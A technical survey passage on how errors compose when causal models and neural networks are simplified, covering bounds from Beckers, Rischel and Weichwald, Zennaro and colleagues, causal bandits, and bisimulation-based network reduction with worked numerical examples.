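Scientists often simplify in two stages. To explain the ideal gas law, for example, they can first approximate by assuming that particles collide without friction, then abstract by replacing the particles' kinetic energies with a temperature. Beckers and colleagues prove a bound for each order, whether approximation or abstraction comes first.

If an exact abstraction is followed by an α-approximation of the resulting simpler model, the total error is at most α. The abstraction adds no error, and the approximation's error is already measured with d_H, the distance on the simpler model's states.

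In the other order, the approximation replaces one detailed model M′_L with another, M_L, and the exact abstraction then simplifies M_L. The approximation's error α now uses a distance d_L between detailed states, which may have little to do with d_H. The total error is at most kα, where k measures how much the abstraction map stretches distances:

k = max over i and u of d_H( τ(M′_L(u, i)), τ(M_L(u, i)) ) / d_L( M′_L(u, i), M_L(u, i) )

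The maximum covers only cases in which the two detailed models differ.

The election with 99 voters shows how large k can be. Let d_L be the share of voters whose votes differ. The simple model keeps only the advertisement and the winner, and the distance between different winners is 1. The proposition gets 40 votes without the advertisement and 50 with it, which is enough to pass. An approximate model of the voters gets one person wrong, so it predicts 49 votes with the advertisement and that the proposition fails.

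The approximation gets one of 99 votes wrong, so its error is α = 1/99, or about 0.01. That vote changes the winner, so k = 1 ÷ (1/99) = 99 and kα = 1. The resulting simple model is an exact abstraction of the approximate voters, but it wrongly predicts that the advertisement makes no difference to the result. With 999,999 voters, k could be as high as 999,999.

If the simple model kept the share of votes instead of the winner, k would be 1. One wrong vote out of 99 changes the share by 1/99. In general, the shares differ by at most the proportion of voters who vote differently, so the map to vote shares is nonexpansive. The map to the winner has a threshold at which a tiny change in the votes has a large effect.

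The bound kα can also be much too high, because k and α may come from different interventions. Suppose that under a second advertisement, 80 of the real voters and 60 of the approximate ones vote for the proposition, and 20 people vote differently in the two models. The proposition passes in both, but α rises to 20/99. Since k is still 99, the bound is 20, although no error can exceed 1.

Computing k exactly requires running both detailed models under every allowed intervention, and those results already give the true error. The Lipschitz constant of τ, the largest factor by which τ can stretch the distance between any two states, is more useful in practice. It is never smaller than k, and it depends only on τ, so an engineer can find it before building the approximate model.

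### Splitting an approximate abstraction

An exact abstraction and an approximation combine into an approximate abstraction, but Beckers and colleagues show that not every approximate abstraction can be split into such a pair.

Their counterexample amounts to three lamps in a row. An outside switch sets lamp 1, lamp 2 copies lamp 1, and lamp 3 copies lamp 2. The simpler model treats lamps 1 and 3 as one variable and lamp 2 as another. In this model, the switch sets lamps 1 and 3, and lamp 2 copies lamp 1. The model is wrong only about lamp 3. If somebody forces lamp 2 on while the switch is off, lamp 3 turns on in the detailed model but stays off in the simpler one.

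Splitting this into an exact abstraction followed by an approximation requires a simple model with the same two variables that matches the lamps exactly. Forcing the pair to "on, off" turns lamp 2 on and forcing it to "off, on" turns lamp 2 off, so lamp 2 must depend on the pair. Forcing lamp 2 on or off changes lamp 3, so the pair must also depend on lamp 2. The definition allows only acyclic models, in which two variables cannot depend on each other, so no such model exists.

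The result depends on that restriction. Rubenstein and colleagues allow cyclic models if the equations have a unique solution under every allowed intervention. In one such model, lamp 1 follows the switch, lamp 2 follows lamp 1, and lamp 3 follows lamp 2. This model matches the lamps exactly, even with lamps 1 and 3 grouped together.

The other split, an approximation followed by an exact abstraction, can also fail. Beckers and colleagues give an example in which the new detailed model would need two variables that each depend on the other. They show that checking a proposed split of either kind is quick, though finding one may require a long search.

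When each variable of the simpler model comes from its own cluster of detailed variables, however, they prove that the second kind of split always exists and that an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. The construction keeps the simpler model and changes the equations of the detailed one. For each context and intervention, it picks a detailed state that τ maps to the state the simpler model predicts. The new equations produce these detailed states, so the simpler model is an exact abstraction of the new detailed model. The lamps also form clusters, so this split exists for them even though the first kind does not.

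The theorem does not limit how far the new detailed model is from the original. The construction can use any detailed state that maps to the right simple state, and the proof allows an arbitrary matching of contexts. Suppose voters 1 to 50 vote for the proposition, and a simple model that keeps only the total correctly predicts 50 votes. The construction may produce a detailed state in which voters 50 to 99 vote for it instead. The original abstraction had an error of 0, but the approximation step in this split has an error of 98/99.

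## Causal errors that add up across levels, 2020 to 2026

The bounds of Beckers and colleagues apply to one exact abstraction combined with one approximation, but simplifying a model repeatedly means combining several steps that are all approximate. Eigil Rischel proposed a causal error for this purpose in a 2020 master's thesis, and Rischel and Weichwald developed it in 2021. If one simplification has error e₁ and the next has error e₂, their combined error is at most e₁ + e₂.

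### Two small errors and a large total

Kullback–Leibler divergence lacks this property, as Rischel and Weichwald show with a room that has two air conditioners. Each has settings from 1 to 100, and the temperature scale also runs from 1 to 100. In the full model, the probability of temperature n is proportional to

- 1/n² if both air conditioners are at 100,
- 1/n³ if only the first is at 100,
- 1/100ⁿ if the first is at any other setting.

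When nobody intervenes, all settings are equally likely and the two air conditioners are independent.

A medium model ignores the second air conditioner. When the first is at 100, it mixes the first two distributions with weights of 1 and 99 percent, because the second air conditioner is at 100 only 1 percent of the time. A small model ignores both air conditioners and always predicts the overall mixture. The table uses natural logarithms to compare the three predictions when somebody sets both air conditioners to 100.

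| Comparison | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full to medium | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Medium to small | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Sum of the two steps | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Full to small | 1.52 | 0.37 |

In bits, the three Jensen–Shannon distances are 0.24, 0.26 and 0.45. The probability of a temperature above 1 is 39 percent in the full model, 17 percent in the medium one and 1.2 percent in the small one. (The paper prints 0.01 percent for the small model, but its formulas give 1.2.)

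The divergence from full to small is the divergence from full to medium plus the average of log(medium/small) under the full model's probabilities. The divergence from medium to small averages the same logarithm under the medium model's probabilities. At temperatures of 4 or more, the medium model's probabilities are about 100 times the small model's, so the logarithm is about 4.6. The medium model reaches those temperatures 3.5 percent of the time and the full model 17 percent of the time, which raises the average from 0.39 under the medium model to 1.30 under the full model.

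In general, the total error has no upper limit. Rischel and Weichwald show this with three distributions over the positive integers, whose probabilities are proportional to 1/x², 1/x³ and 1/2ˣ. The divergence from the first to the second is finite. For large x, the log ratio of either of the first two to the third grows in proportion to x, and the average of x is infinite under the first distribution but finite under the second. The divergence from the first to the third is therefore infinite, while the divergence from the second to the third is finite. Moving the first and third distributions toward the second makes the two finite divergences as small as desired and leaves the other infinite. Cutting the distributions off at a large enough number gives examples on finite sets in which both steps are below any chosen error and the total is above any chosen size.

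### What a transformation contains

A transformation from a detailed model to a simpler one has three parts in their framework:

- A variable map assigns each detailed variable to a simple one, so that every simple variable has a group of detailed variables behind it.
- A measurement function computes the value of each simple variable from the values in its group.
- An intervention kernel gives, for each value that somebody might force on a simple variable, a probability distribution over ways of setting its group.

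A kernel assigns each input a probability distribution over outputs. For total cholesterol, the measurement function adds LDL and HDL, and the intervention kernel gives how often a diet that raises the total does so by raising LDL and how often by raising HDL.

The transformation's error compares two ways of forcing a set of simple variables to chosen values. The first is to force them in the simple model. The second is to draw a detailed intervention from the kernel, carry it out in the detailed model and apply the measurement function to the result. Each gives a distribution over all the simple variables. The error is the largest Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions, over every set of simple variables and every choice of values.

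Rischel and Weichwald's 2021 error can be small even when one simple intervention covers detailed interventions with very different effects, although they expect it to be large in that case. Suppose half of the diets that raise total cholesterol by 20 units increase the risk of heart disease from 10 to 14 percent, and the other half reduce it to 6 percent. A simple model that predicts a risk of 10 percent after this intervention has an error of 0, because the definition mixes the diets before comparing the models, and their effects cancel. The version by Beckers and colleagues that uses an intervention distribution compares first and averages afterward, so it would count both effects. A small error under the 2021 definition therefore guarantees accuracy only for the usual mixture of diets, not for any single diet.

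### Why the errors add

The distance between two kernels is the largest Jensen–Shannon distance between their output distributions for the same input. The proof uses two facts about this distance, and both follow from the guessing game in which a player sees one sample and guesses its source.

First, applying the same further kernel to both outputs cannot increase the distance, because the player then sees only a processed sample, which carries no more information about its source than the original sample.

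Second, choosing the input at random cannot increase the distance either. The distance is already measured at the most revealing input, and a random input would give the player no greater advantage, even if they learned which one came up.

Let I, I′ and I″ be the kernels that give the outcome of each intervention in the full, medium and small models. The first simplification has measurement function m₁ and intervention kernel i₁, and the second has m₂ and i₂. Reading each product from right to left, the triangle inequality gives

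d(I″, m₂m₁ I i₁i₂) ≤ d(I″, m₂ I′ i₂) + d(m₂ I′ i₂, m₂m₁ I i₁i₂)

The first term on the right is at most the second simplification's error. Both kernels in the last term start with i₂ and end with m₂. By the two facts, removing these shared parts cannot reduce the distance, so the last term is at most d(I′, m₁ I i₁), which is at most the first simplification's error. This holds for every intervention on the small model, so the error of the combined simplification is at most the sum of the two errors. The argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality and for which the two facts hold.

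The same reasoning applies when comparing a model with reality. In a laboratory version of the guessing game, one player chooses an intervention and tosses a coin. Depending on the toss, they either carry out the intervention and measure the result or draw a result from the model. The other player states a probability that the result is real and scores 1 plus the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer. The highest possible average score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real distribution of results and the model's.

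Suppose experiments show that this score is at most 0.01 bits for a detailed model, so the model is at most 0.1 from reality. A simplification of that model with an error of 0.2 is then at most 0.3 from reality, so the best score against it is at most 0.09 bits. This bound requires no new experiments, as long as the laboratory carries out the simple model's interventions according to the intervention kernel and measures its variables with the measurement function.

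### Choosing a distance between outcomes

The first of the two facts does not hold for the Kantorovich distance if the maps between models are unrestricted. Rischel and Weichwald give a minimal counterexample with two points that are 1 apart in one space and 2 apart in another. Moving from the first space to the second doubles the distance between the distributions concentrated on each point. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit similarly multiplies every error by 1.8.

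Their repair is to allow only nonexpansive maps, which they call short maps. A weaker condition still gives a bound. If the second measurement function stretches distances by at most a factor L, the proof above gives

total error ≤ L × e₁ + e₂

The intervention kernels do not need such a condition, because averaging over inputs cannot increase the worst-case Kantorovich distance. In the election example, the map from votes to the winner has L = 99.

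With Jensen–Shannon distance, every map is nonexpansive, including the map to the winner, but this is less useful than it seems. If a model of the voters always gets exactly one vote wrong, its vote record never equals the true one, so the distance is already at its maximum of 1 and the map to the winner cannot increase it.

Beckers and colleagues had argued for letting the researcher choose a distance that reflects what matters. Rischel and Weichwald object that a distance between outcomes of the simpler model requires the modeller to judge the importance of variables they have only just invented. It also requires knowing what the model is for, and someone who knows this can evaluate the model directly on its task. When the task is unknown, they argue, a measure based on information is better because it does not depend on the task.

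In the air conditioner example, the choice of measure changes which simplification looks worse. The mean temperatures in the three models are 3.2, 1.4 and 1.0. Each simplification shifts probability only toward lower temperatures, so the Kantorovich distances are the differences between the means, about 1.8 for the first step and 0.4 for the second. By this measure, the first simplification caused most of the error. By Jensen–Shannon distance the two are about equally bad, and by Kullback–Leibler divergence the second is worse. The Kantorovich distance is the relevant measure for a person who pays for cooling by the degree.

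The second objection also omits the middle case of a single Kantorovich distance, which covers many scores at once, so a modeller can use it without knowing the task in advance. The first objection is much weaker when every model includes the same outcome, such as temperature in degrees. Jensen–Shannon distance is still useful for comparing candidate models before modellers have chosen an outcome, and a small value limits the difference in the probability of every event. It cannot by itself limit an error in degrees or dollars, because a very rare outcome can be arbitrarily far away.

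### A useless model with no error

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, point out that a low error does not make a model useful. In their example, smoking leaves tar in the lungs with probability 0.8, and tar raises the probability of lung cancer from 0.1 to 0.4. Making somebody smoke therefore raises the probability of lung cancer from 0.1 to 0.34. A simpler model leaves out tar and puts this probability at 0.6 without smoking and 0.8 with it. Its error is 0.385 using natural logarithms, or 0.46 using base-2 logarithms. A model with a single variable that can take only one value has an error of 0, because both routes always end at that value.

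To detect such losses, Zennaro and colleagues also translate from the simple model back to the detailed one. They use the Moore–Penrose inverse of the abstraction map, which here spreads probability evenly over the detailed values that map to each simple value. This gives four errors, depending on which model the intervention starts in and which model's outcomes they compare.

| Error | Intervention starts in | Outcomes compared in | Always zero for a one-value model | Adds across levels |
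|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency (IC) | detailed model | simple model | yes | yes |
| Interventional information loss (IIL) | detailed model | detailed model | no | no |
| Interventional superresolution information loss (ISIL) | simple model | simple model | yes | no |
| Interventional superresolution consistency (ISC) | simple model | detailed model | no | no |

IC is close to the 2021 error, but it checks every detailed intervention separately, so the two kinds of diet could not cancel out. None of the four errors is larger than IIL or smaller than ISIL. Zennaro and colleagues state that only IC is zero for a one-value model, but by their own ordering ISIL cannot exceed IC, so it must be zero too.

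Even IIL ranks the one-value model above the two-variable one in the smoking example. Translated back, the one-value model gives everyone a 0.5 probability of lung cancer, for an error of 0.32 in natural logarithms. The two-variable model's error is still 0.385, because 0.6 is further from 0.1 than 0.5 is. IIL penalizes the useless model for the information it leaves out, but a poorly calibrated model can still have a larger error.

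### Which of the four errors add

Zennaro and colleagues state that all four errors add across levels. Their proof is sound for IC, but for the other three errors it assumes that undoing two abstractions one after the other gives the same result as undoing them together, which is false when the groups have different sizes.

Let a detailed variable X have the values 1, 2 and 3, and let Y be 1 only when X is 1. The first abstraction renames 1 as a and merges 2 and 3 into b. The second merges a and b into a single value, and its model gives Y = 1 a probability of ½. Both steps have an ISIL of 0. In the second step, the even spread over a and b makes Y equal to 1 half the time, which matches the model. But if the two steps are evaluated as one abstraction, the even spread is over 1, 2 and 3, so Y is 1 only a third of the time. The error is then 0.14 in bits, although the two step errors add up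 to 0.

Merging outcomes in the same way produces counterexamples for IIL and ISC. The 2021 framework avoids the problem because each transformation includes its intervention kernel, and the kernel for two steps is defined by combining the two kernels. All four errors would add if each transformation also included the translation back to detailed outcomes, and these translations were combined in the same way.

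For all four errors, the total can also be far smaller than the sum of the errors from each step. If the second simplification reverses a mistake made by the first, both steps have positive errors but the total is 0.

### Putting an abstraction back into the detailed model

Zennaro and colleagues ran an experiment relevant to composition in context, using a simulated lung cancer model with twelve variables, including smoking, coughing, fatigue and car accidents. They replaced the part that leads from smoking to coughing and fatigue with a simple model of smoking and a two-valued health index, and searched for the best definition of the index.

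The lowest IC, 0.029, came from an index that gives the same value to patients with both symptoms and patients with neither. The lowest IIL, 0.160, came from an index that separates patients with both symptoms from everyone else. Each index was then translated back into symptoms, and the detailed model was used to predict car accidents, which depend partly on fatigue.

| Probability of a car accident | Nonsmokers | Smokers |
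|---|---|---|
| Detailed model alone | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| With the index that minimizes IC | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| With the index that minimizes IIL | 0.43 | 0.68 |

The first index predicts its own value almost perfectly, with the two routes giving probabilities of 0.607 and 0.600 for nonsmokers. But it discards information that the rest of the model depends on, so a small IC does not bound the error when the simple part replaces the original in a larger system. IIL compares outcomes in the detailed model, where the rest of the system uses them. The index that minimizes IIL did better, but its prediction for nonsmokers was still off by 0.25.

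### Errors along a causal chain

Zennaro and colleagues use a three-variable counterexample to show that none of the four errors composes along successive causal steps, which they call "vertical" composition. In the detailed model, X affects Y, Y affects Z, and X also affects Z directly. The simple model has the same variables but lacks the direct effect of X on Z. The errors from X to Y and from Y to Z can both be 0 while the error from X to Z is not.

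A hotel door shows how large the difference can be. The lock's code X is equally likely to be any of 100 codes. A machine copies it onto a guest's card, so the card's code Y equals X. The door opens (Z = 1) if the two codes match. In the simple model, the machine still copies the lock's code onto the card, but the door opens with probability 0.01 whatever code is on the card.

Forcing the lock's code has the same effect on the card's code in both models. Forcing the card's code leaves the lock's code random, so the door opens with probability 0.01, as the simple model predicts. But if we force the lock's code and the machine then writes the card, the real door always opens, while the simple model still gives a probability of 0.01. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions is 0.98 in bits, close to the maximum of 1.

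An overall error that takes the worst case over every pair of variable sets catches this mistake, because it includes the pair of lock and door. But the number of pairs grows quickly. A simple model with ten variables has 57,002 pairs of non-overlapping, nonempty sets. Zennaro and colleagues therefore offer a shorter list, which pairs each variable only with its direct causes in the simple model and needs at most ten checks for ten variables. For the hotel door, this list contains only lock to card and card to door, and the overall error computed from it is 0.

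The short list is better when it includes the intervention of interest. In a second experiment, on how a person's environment affects lung cancer, Zennaro and colleagues used the short list to select an abstraction, which gave probabilities that were off by 0.12 to 0.18. A longer list, covering every pair of sets in which the first can affect the second, led to errors of 0.22 to 0.28 because the search had to balance many interventions.

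Errors for single interventions do not bound the error for joint ones either. Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end, and each switch is independently up half the time. Forcing one switch leaves the light on half the time, so a model that treats the light as a coin toss has no error for either switch alone. Forcing both switches determines whether the light is on, and the model's error rises to 0.56 in bits.

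### Comparing one mechanism at a time

Errors do add along steps if one compares mechanisms instead of the results of interventions. For each simple variable v, let εᵥ be the largest Jensen–Shannon distance between two ways of computing v. The first is to run the detailed mechanisms of v's group and then abstract the result. The second is to abstract the causes and then run the simple mechanism. The maximum is over all settings of the detailed variables that influence the group, including any that the simple model ignores.

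Assume that every detailed variable belongs to a group, that the groups follow the same causal order as the simple variables, and that interventions force whole groups. One can then replace the detailed mechanisms one at a time. By the two facts behind the 2021 proof, each replacement changes the distribution over outcomes by at most εᵥ. For a chain from X to Y to Z, this gives

error from X to Z ≤ ε_Y + ε_Z

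In the hotel example, ε_Y is 0 and ε_Z is 0.98. The door's mechanism depends on both codes, and the two models differ most when the codes match. The bound therefore equals the true error, 0.98.

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), Robin Lorenz and Sean Tull study a strengthened form of constructive abstraction that requires equality for each mechanism separately, not only for the results of interventions. The sum above extends the same idea to mechanisms that only nearly agree.

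The stricter comparison can reject a model that is good enough for its purpose. If the hotel's staff only tamper with cards and never reprogram locks, the simple model predicts every result correctly, but its mechanism error is 0.98.

### A bound on expected reward

*Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) bounds the loss from basing a decision on the simple model, which neither Jensen–Shannon distance nor any of the four errors measures. The bound applies to bandit problems, in which a decision-maker repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Here each action is an intervention on a causal model, and one variable of the model is the reward.

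The bound uses two errors, each taken at the worst action. The first, e, is the usual abstraction error for the reward. It compares the simple model's reward distribution with the detailed one after abstraction. The second, s, is the reward discrepancy, the distance between the detailed reward distribution before and after abstraction. If μ(a) is the expected reward of action a and μ′(a′) is that of its counterpart in the simple model, then

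|μ(a) − μ′(a′)| ≤ e + s

*Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) measures both errors with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which uses the root-mean-square distance between matched outcomes instead of the average distance. This distance is never smaller than the difference between the two distributions' means, so the bound follows from the triangle inequality. For example, if the abstraction rounds rewards to the nearest 10, s is at most 5, so with e = 2 no action's expected reward changes by more than 7.

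A one-value model in which every action earns 5 can have e = 0, but its reward discrepancy s is at least 5 if some action really earns 10 on average.

The sum e + s composes across levels without any condition on the maps. Rewards are numbers in the same units in every model, so the difference between the full and small models is at most (e₁ + s₁) + (e₂ + s₂). The error e alone could grow if the second abstraction stretched the reward scale, but s₂ would then include the stretching.

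Dyer and colleagues use the bound to narrow a search. Let a be the best action in the detailed model, and let b be one whose counterpart b′ is the best in the simple model. Moving from μ′(a′) to μ(a) costs at most e + s, μ(a) is at least μ(b), and moving from μ(b) to μ′(b′) costs at most e + s again. Therefore

μ′(a′) ≥ μ′(b′) − 2(e + s)

A decision-maker can save resources by trying all the actions in the simple model, discarding those that fall more than 2(e + s) below the best, and testing only the rest in the detailed model. Sampling error could still eliminate a good action, but enough trials in the simple model make this unlikely.

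They tested the method on a simulated epidemic. The detailed model had ten communities of 100 people, and the choice was which one to lock down. The simple model had four communities of 50 people and time steps four times as long. After 20 trials of the simple model, the method lost less reward over 100 trials of the detailed model than a standard algorithm that started from scratch, as long as the threshold for discarding actions was small enough.

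The experiment varied this threshold instead of calculating it from e + s. The calculated value would probably have been too large to rule out any action. The reward was minus the number of infected people, summed over all time points. The detailed model has 1,000 people and 101 time points, and the simple one has 200 people and 26 time points. If a similar share of people is infected in both, the detailed total is almost 20 times as large. The gap between the two totals counts fully toward e + s, so the threshold would exceed any difference between actions in the simple model. Rescaling the simple model's reward would remove most of this gap without changing which action is best.

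Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires knowing e + s in advance. Measuring that sum means trying every action in both models, which uses up the time the simple model was supposed to save. They suggest an expert might supply a safe upper limit.

### When the noise changes

The errors e and s also depend on the probabilities of the contexts. Felekis and colleagues study robust abstractions, which allow these probabilities to vary. In their models, each variable is a function of its causes plus random noise, and the abstraction maps are linear functions, such as sums and averages.

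Let e₀ be the root-mean-square error for one intervention under the estimated noise, and suppose that the noise may shift by up to r_L in the detailed model and r_H in the simple one. Their bound for the worst case is then

worst-case error ≤ e₀ + r_H + ‖T‖ r_L

where ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which the abstraction map T can stretch a distance. A map that averages 100 variables has a factor of 0.1, and a map that adds them has a factor of 10. A shift of 0.05 in the detailed noise therefore contributes 0.005 to the bound in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

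The formula adds each shift directly to the values of the variables and keeps the rest of their equations fixed. In an actual causal model, a shift in one variable also changes the variables that depend on it. If a room's temperature rises by 10 degrees for each unit of heating, a shift of 0.1 in the heating's noise changes the temperature by 1 degree, and the formula has no term for this amplification.

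Felekis and colleagues chose the abstraction map that minimizes the worst-case error and tested it on data with added noise. On images of colored digits, the average squared error was 215, compared with 22,201 for the same method without protection against shifts and 471 for the best of the other methods. On battery manufacturing data, the advantage was much smaller (297 against 320, both with a standard deviation of around 150). In simulations with linear mechanisms and no added noise, the unprotected method was slightly more accurate.

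## Error bounds through the layers of a neural network, 2021 to 2026

Proving something about a neural network takes much longer as the network grows, so verification researchers have tried to use bisimulation to shrink networks first. A network passes its input through a series of layers made of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, sums the results, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function. A common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

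None of this involves chance, so researchers measure the difference between output values instead of comparing probabilities.

### Merging neurons

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) sorts the neurons of each layer into groups. Two neurons can share a group if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. Suppose two neurons in one layer always have the same value x. In the next layer, one neuron receives them with weights 1 and 3, and another with weights 2 and 2. Both of these neurons receive a total of 4x, so a single neuron with an incoming weight of 4 can replace them. The smaller network gives the same output for every input.

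Probabilistic bisimulation compares the total probability of moving into each class, whereas this definition compares the total weight arriving from each group. *Compressing neural networks via formal methods* similarly adapts lumpability, a condition for merging the states of a Markov chain.

Trained weights almost never match exactly. Prabhakar therefore defines a δ-bisimulation, in which the biases and total incoming weights of neurons in the same group may differ by up to δ. With this tolerance, there is no single best way to merge neurons. If three neurons have incoming weights of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and δ is 0.2, the middle one can join either neighbor, but the three cannot all share a group.

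An example network has one input, two hidden ReLU neurons with incoming weights 0.8 and 1.0, and an output that adds their values. An input of 1 gives an output of 1.8. Merging the hidden neurons means using one of the two weights for both, so the output becomes 1.6 or 2.0, an error of 0.2 either way.

### A bound that depends on depth

For a network with k layers after the input, Prabhakar bounds the error in each output by

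b × ((2a)ᵏ − 1) / (2a − 1), where a = λnw and b = λ(pM + 1)δ

Here λ is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for ReLU), n is the number of neurons in the widest layer, w is the largest absolute weight, p is the largest number of groups in any layer, and M bounds the size of the neurons' values. The paper prints (2/a)ᵏ instead of (2a)ᵏ. This appears to be a misprint, and Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) correct it in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*.

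Prabhakar sets M to the network's Lipschitz constant times the largest input. That works only if an input of zero produces zeros in every layer, so a network with biases needs a separate bound.

In the example with two hidden neurons, a is 2, M is 1.8 and b is 0.56. The bound is 2.8, which is 14 times the true error and larger than the output.

The bound is proportional to δ, but each added layer multiplies it by about 2a when 2a is well above 1. With four layers of 100 neurons, weights up to 0.1 and values up to 1, a is 10, and even δ = 0.001 gives a bound of about 850.

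The factor of 2 is avoidable. It comes from requiring neurons in the same group to have similar values, since two neurons that are each within e of the merged neuron can be 2e apart. But the proof for a single layer uses only the distance from each original neuron to the merged one. Replacing 2a with a throughout reduces the bound in the last example to about 112, which is still useless for outputs no larger than 1.

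### The error from one layer to the next

The same reasoning applies to any approximation that replaces a network layer by layer. Suppose the values entering a layer are off by at most some old error. If the original layer processed these slightly wrong values, its output would be off by at most s times that error, where the stretch factor s is the layer's Lipschitz constant. Using the approximate layer instead adds at most r, the layer's own error. Therefore

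new error ≤ s × old error + r

Each layer's own error r must hold for the values that the approximate network produces. It can instead be measured on the original network's values if s is the stretch factor of the approximate layer.

If every layer has the same s and r, the error after k layers is at most r(sᵏ − 1)/(s − 1), or kr when s is 1. With r = 0.01, the bounds are:

| Stretch factor | 1 layer | 5 layers | 10 layers | 20 layers |
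|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0194 | 0.01998 | just under 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 10.23 | 10,486 |

When the stretch factor s is below 1, the error never exceeds r/(1 − s), just as a control system's output error stays bounded when its dynamics shrink differences. Errors in probability at most add up from step to step, but a network's layers can multiply errors, as in the last row.

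With a stretch factor of 2, the first layer's own error doubles in each of the nine later layers and contributes 5.12 of the total 10.23, while the last layer contributes 0.01. Accuracy therefore matters most in the early layers. Chau and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they repaired shrunken networks by repeatedly restoring whichever removed neuron helped most. Most of the restored neurons were in the first layer.

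Layer errors therefore compose along steps, and the result bounds the network's behavior on every input covered by the individual layers' errors. A network that picks the highest-scoring label keeps its choice if the top score leads by more than twice the error in each score, as with the gap between the two best actions in planning. Errors also add across levels, because each simplified network takes the same inputs and gives the same kind of output. In a larger system, the component that receives the output can amplify the error again.

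The recursion can still greatly overestimate the error. Suppose the odd-numbered layers double the first of two values and halve the second, and the even-numbered layers do the reverse. Every layer has a stretch factor of 2, so the bound after ten layers is 10.23. But each layer undoes the previous layer's stretching, and tracking the two values separately gives a largest possible error of 0.15.

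### Errors measured on data

Chau and colleagues implemented δ-bisimulation for the first time and compared it with a method of their own. Their method runs the network on sample inputs, records every neuron's values, and removes neurons whose values are close to a weighted sum of the values of other neurons in the same layer.

In four-layer handwritten-digit classifiers with at least 400 neurons per layer, their method removed 80 percent of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy. Bisimulation could remove only 55 percent. It compares only weights, so it can count two neurons as different even if they behave the same on typical inputs.

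Their error bound follows the same recursion. A layer's own error depends on how well the weighted sums match the removed neurons, and its stretch factor depends on the size of the original weights and how much the replacement changes them. Unlike Prabhakar's bound, it covers a set of inputs at once and does not require the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

An error bound over a set of inputs requires a limit on the mismatch for every input in the set. Recorded values give that limit only for the recorded inputs, and for those it is easier to run both networks and compare their outputs. On new images, some neurons had a larger mismatch than on any training image, although the typical mismatch was much smaller. Chau and colleagues found that errors in practice were far below the worst-case bounds, but no theory yet turns this into a guarantee for new inputs.

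### Running two networks as one

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, avoid the recursion by comparing the two complete networks. They merge the original and compressed networks into one network that feeds both the same input. If one has fewer layers, they add layers to it that pass values on unchanged. A final layer subtracts one output from the other, so the merged network computes the exact difference for any input.

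A verification tool then computes a set that contains every output the merged network can produce from a given region of inputs. The largest absolute value in this set bounds the error for the whole region, including untested inputs. The bound can also account for stretching in one layer that a later layer reverses.

The tightness of the bound depends on how the tool describes the set. A tool that stores only an interval for each neuron does not record which values occur together. If it compares a network with an identical copy, and both outputs lie between 0 and 10, it gives 10 as the bound on their difference. Dividing the inputs into smaller regions reduces this problem but takes longer.

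In one example, Xiang and Shao generated a random network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons and trained a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons to imitate it. They calculated an error bound of 26.12. Whether this is small depends on the range of the outputs, which they plot but do not state. A network that always output the midpoint of this range would have an error of at most half the range, so the bound improves on such a constant only if the range is wider than about 52.

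Their second test used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that consists of 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They compressed 27 of the networks to two layers of 10 neurons and checked one safety property. If the compressed network's outputs stay farther from the unsafe region than the calculated error, the original network is safe too.

This method proved 18 of the 27 networks safe, with calculated errors of at most 0.0254. Six more were safe, but their errors of 0.037 to 0.184 were too large for the method to prove it. The other three were unsafe, and the method cannot prove a network unsafe.

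Checking the compressed networks first saved Xiang and Shao a modest 19 percent of the time, though they describe the saving as significant. Checking all 27 original networks took 2,238 seconds. Checking the compressed networks took 13 seconds, but nine cases remained unsettled, and checking those on the original networks took another 1,792 seconds. These times do not include calculating the errors, which requires a merged network larger than the original.

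The method is more worthwhile when one error calculation can serve many checks. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Shao, 2023), a network controls a system such as a car's adaptive cruise control, and verification has to bound the network's output at each time step. Using a smaller network reduces the computation at every step. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (Cooke, Mo and Xiang, 2023) uses the same construction to compare a network with its quantized version, which stores numbers less precisely. In *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation*, Chen, Mo and colleagues train the compressed network to imitate the original more closely, which reduces the error.

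### Proofs that carry over without an error

Some methods build the approximation into the smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) merges neurons with similar bounds for a given region of inputs and keeps an interval containing all the values they can take. The smaller network then allows every output the original can produce, and possibly others. If none of these outputs violates a property, the original network satisfies it too.

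*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses such merging to find sets of input features that are sufficient to fix a network's classification, however the other features vary within a given limit. If a set is sufficient for the merged network, it is also sufficient for the original. These guarantees compose across levels without adding up error terms, because a proof for the smallest network carries over to the next and then to the original. However, a failed proof gives no information about the original network, and the method doesn't measure how close the proof came to succeeding.

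### Dividing a budget among units

*Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues, 2026) studies where to allow the most error when approximating a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, in which each unit learns its own curved activation function. The method replaces each curve with straight segments. More segments reduce a unit's error but make the network harder to verify.

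To combine the errors, they apply the recursion to each unit separately instead of using one stretch factor for a whole layer. In the example with alternating layers, this gives the correct limit of 0.15. The error of an output is then at most

S₁e₁ + S₂e₂ + … + Sₙeₙ

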